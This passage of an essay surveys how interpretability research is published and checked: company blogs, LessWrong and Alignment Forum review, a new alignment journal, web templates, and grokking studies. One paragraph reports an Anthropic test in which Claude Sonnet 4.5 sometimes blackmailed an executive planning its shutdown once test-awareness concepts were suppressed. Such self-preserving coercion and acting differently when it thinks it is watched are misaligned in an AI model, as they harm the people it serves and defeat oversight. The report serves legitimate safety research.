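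These releases let outsiders check whether a method works, but not whether Anthropic's findings about Claude are correct. When Nanda's arithmetic experiment failed on Qwen, the failure could have come from the replication, the difference between the models or a flaw in the original result. Finding out which would take access to Claude's internals. The need for such access is also the strongest argument for company research, since somebody has to study the models people use, and only their makers currently can.

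Anthropic publishes some findings that reflect badly on Claude. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Nanda questioned this experiment because the suppression might simply change which words the model writes, and so its later behaviour. Readers still can't know which results the company decided not to publish.

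The team has recently moved away from the project it took over from Distill. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the past year, it had turned to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One reason was that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

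Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the original Circuits articles and helped draft Distill's hiatus essay, now works at Goodfire and disputes superposition, an idea behind much of the site's research. Superposition is the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers have to train a second model to separate them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence, which came from an image model with an awkward design. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer made sense, but with ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of them do. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe individual neurons in language models concisely and predict when they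 will fire.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows Program, soon published results that point to the same conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so single neurons don't fully explain the model's behavior. Their article is on Anthropic's alignment blog and the other two are on Goodfire's websites, whereas Distill published both sides of its 2019 debate itself.

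## What do independent blogs and forums offer in place of an editor?

Researchers without a company website like Anthropic's mostly publish on forums and personal sites. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the field, reports that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. The main forums were LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They give authors an audience, comments and some help with drafts, but how carefully anyone checks a post depends largely on how much interest it attracts.

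### Who may post

LessWrong is open to the public. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, which launched in 2018 and is much more selective. In 2021, only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review, according to the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Everyone else could submit a post and wait a few days for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope a member would promote it. Working professionally on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, did not guarantee membership. The organizers wanted several members to be excited about a candidate's work, partly because every member can also act as a curator by promoting other people's posts.

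The standard for posts is lower than the standard for membership. The organizers welcome any thought an author would mention to a lab colleague, and Anthropic describes its informal updates similarly. The organizers argued that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" suited a young field better than journals did.

The rating comes from votes, which add up to a score called karma. A vote takes a second and includes no explanation. In the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong post about improving review, one critic complained that people read most posts within a couple of days or not at all, and that many voters read only the title. The critic offered no data, but the contrast with academic papers, which can gather citations for years, seems fair.

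### The yearly review

LessWrong tries to correct for early enthusiasm with a yearly review of the previous year's posts. Users have two weeks to nominate posts, a month to review them and two weeks to cast final votes. A post needs two positive votes to reach the reviewing stage and at least one review to reach the final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can cast at most 11 votes of strength 9.

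A member of the site's team explained in *Are we full of bullshit?*, the call for reviews of posts from 2024, that the reviews are meant to check whether posts that excited people still make sense. The site keeps any critical review that earns at least 10 karma on display beside a winning post. Distill had similarly planned to print serious objections in an article's margin. But one user noticed a perverse incentive. A post needs a review to qualify for the final vote, so the first person to criticize a weak post may help it get there.

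LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and *Voting results for the 2024 Review* counts 671 nominations. Only 196 posts, about 4%, received at least one review and a positive vote total. The reviews came from 94 people and covered all topics on the site, not just AI, so most interpretability posts probably went unreviewed.

### Help with drafts

LessWrong has offered authors free feedback on drafts since about 2021. In an early notice, *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*, the team told authors they could also bring an idea without a draft. The service was still running in 2025, when Justis, the professional editor who provides it, described it in *PSA*. Any user with 100 karma can ask for help with anything from typos to the soundness of an argument, and usually gets a reply within about a day.

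Distill's editors thought help should come early in a project, and this service allows that. But it is closer to good copy-editing than to Distill's mentoring. One contractor, Justis, covers every subject on the site, and can follow most technical posts but may not know which control experiment is missing. The service also doesn't include designing figures.

Longer mentoring now happens in research training programs. Saphra and Wiegreffe call one of them, MATS, a key point of entry since 2021 for people entering interpretability from outside machine learning. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and its autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks, according to PulseAugur's *AI alignment*, a news digest. A mentor can shape a project before the experiments exist, and can become a co-author without a conflict of interest because the mentor doesn't decide whether a journal accepts the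 result. Getting involved too late and conflicts of interest were two of the problems that had worn out Distill's editors. But MATS trains people to do safety research, and interactive explanation is at most a sideline.

### Attempts at peer review

In 2021, the researchers Shimi, Collman and Perret tried formal review on the Alignment Forum to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* collects their in-depth reviews of forum posts. One of the posts was about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. The LessWrong team's *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* later described the project as a round of review led by Adam Shimi rather than a continuing service.

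The LessWrong team next suggested that alignment researchers use the yearly review for this purpose. In the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about which research was worth doing instead of giving authors the comments on details that they needed. Shah also thought that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge technical papers. Another user replied that reviewers didn't have to be more competent than authors, as long as they tended to make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

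Shah already gave authors private feedback on papers, and estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work. But readers never see private feedback, so they can't tell whether experts have examined a post.

*An Alignment Journal features and policies*, by the journal's organizers, describes forum feedback as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced the journal in *An Alignment Journal coming soon* as a venue for work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets. Several people had suggested an alignment journal earlier, but they were busy and nothing came of it.

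The organizers' main remedy is to pay reviewers, and they expect to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review two weeks early would earn $1,500, including a bonus for writing a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper's strengths, its caveats and who should read it. The organizers also plan to format articles mainly for the web and register DOIs. By early September 2026, they were taking papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

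The Alignment Journal could do several of the editorial jobs Distill did, but probably not for the kind of research Distill was best known for. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, editors will turn away interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". Most of Distill's Circuits articles would probably fail that test. An explanatory article on alignment theory might have a better chance, because the editors will consider insightful synthesis that isn't strictly new.

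### Personal sites and templates

Authors who want full control over their figures can build a website for a single project, as David Ha did for *World Models*, in which a neural network learns a simulation of a game and an AI agent practises inside it. *World Models* also exists as an ordinary paper. Such pairings have become normal for high-profile AI labs, according to *Visually dynamic scientific publishing*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Other researchers cite the paper, while the website explains the work. Distill did not allow this arrangement because it had a rule against duplicate publication.

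Personal sites can also be good for teaching. After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda wrote guides for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability and recorded video walkthroughs of papers. In 2023, the host of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, introduced Nanda as an independent researcher who was also producing resources to build the field. But a personal site has only the readers its owner can attract. In *Interlude* (2022), Nanda announced research but told readers that the blog wasn't the best place for technical write-ups and linked to one elsewhere.

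Building a Distill-style page has become easier. *Distill Basics* documents a version of the format for users of R, a programming language for statistics, and *The Distill Template* adapts the journal's design for blogs. The AI company Hugging Face offers a more elaborate tool, *Bringing paper to life* (2025), which it presents as a direct continuation of Distill. Authors write in Markdown, a simple text format, and the software produces the web page, the bibliography and a PDF. The company's showcase includes *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to training language models.

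These templates cover much of the web development, one of the three kinds of expertise that Oderinwale thought a Distill article needed, but the author still has to come up with an explanation worth illustrating. Hugging Face lets authors embed interactive charts, but someone has to decide what the reader should be able to change and write the code for it. AI coding tools should make the code easier to write, which would leave choosing the figure as the harder part. The template also has a space for a DOI, but the author has to get one.

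### One idea in three venues

Research on grokking shows how an idea can benefit from moving between venues. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones, then abruptly starts getting the new ones right after much more training. A standard test case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 67, for example, 2 + 66 gives 1.

Nanda and Lieberum published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022. They reverse engineered a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that it used trigonometry. Nanda also disabled part of this method at different points in training and measured how much worse the model became. The damage grew smoothly before the model suddenly succeeded on new examples, so the model had been learning the general method all along.

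The post linked to a notebook with the code and interactive graphics. It also included ideas for further research and an invitation to apply for a job as Nanda's assistant. Readers' comments were useful but haphazard. One reader noticed that Nanda had written "low" instead of "high", which reversed the meaning of a sentence. Another, dsj, argued that the sudden change was an artifact of AdamW, a common training algorithm, and in January 2023 added a note explaining why the argument was wrong. Several readers asked basic questions, which Nanda answered.

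The academic version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), followed within months. It centers its argument on the gradual measurements, and Nanda and colleagues gave an oral presentation at ICLR. In a later self-review under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better, but gave most of the credit to the skill of a co-author, Lawrence Chan, who did almost all the work of meeting academic conventions. The paper made the research more respectable and easier to cite, but some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. Nanda thought that going viral on Twitter had done much more than the paper to make people aware of the work.

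Six researchers at Google made the interactive version, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), which explains grokking through simpler networks than Nanda's. It won a prize at VISxAI that year, and an attendee who wrote about the workshop in *Visualization for AI Explainability* (2023) named it one of two favorite talks.

Pearce and colleagues start with an even easier task. A network receives thirty random 1s and 0s and must predict whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. While it is memorizing the training data, it uses all thirty digits. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually removes the connections to the 27 irrelevant digits, and the network generalizes when the last of these connections disappear. For modular addition, readers can move the mouse along a chart of the training run and watch the network's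 weights change from noise to regular waves.

To explain the waves, the researchers built a solution by hand. It places the numbers 0 to 66 around a circle, so that adding means moving further round. In an exact version, the network's score for each possible answer c is proportional to:

cos²(π(a − b)/67) · cos(2π(a + b − c)/67)

Only the last part depends on c, and it peaks when c is the correct answer. A close approximation needs five neurons and 20 parameters. Pearce and colleagues then found the same pattern, repeated at several frequencies, in an ordinary trained network with 3,216 parameters.

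The article improved the checking as well as the clarity. It showed that a different type of network also solves modular addition with trigonometry, and the researchers released their code. They also trained more than a thousand models on the task with 1s and 0s to see when grokking happens. With too little weight decay, the network only memorizes. With more, it groks, and with more still, it generalizes from the start. With too much, it learns nothing. The researchers included an awkward case, in which a small network began to generalize and then went back to memorizing, although its weights still formed waves.

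Few forum posts get this much attention. Nanda's was popular from the start, gained experienced co-authors, and was about a puzzle that already interested people outside interpretability.

### The split from academic research

Forum publication also had a drawback, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a split between two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had studied the inner workings of language models since at least 2016 and had run their own workshop since 2018. From about 2021, a second group arrived, many of them drawn by concern about catastrophic risks from AI. They posted where the older group didn't look, and many NLP researchers didn't know the newer community existed. Some people in AI safety opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

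As a result, newcomers reinvented methods and credited the wrong people. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see what changes. In a popular guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. They also note that the reading lists in popular tutorials often start with work from 2021 or 2022. A reviewer from the older community would probably have caught such gaps. The LessWrong critic who complained about voters also observed that research posts there routinely cite little or no earlier work.

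NLP researchers kept complaining about neglected work after the newcomers started publishing at academic conferences, so forums were not the only cause. The newcomers preferred general machine learning conferences to the specialist NLP venues where the older group reviewed papers, as Nanda conceded in a 2023 panel. The main NLP association also discouraged them with a preprint policy it has since changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and by 2024 they saw signs that the groups were coming together. Longstanding NLP researchers often spoke at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and many had begun to use the term for their own work.
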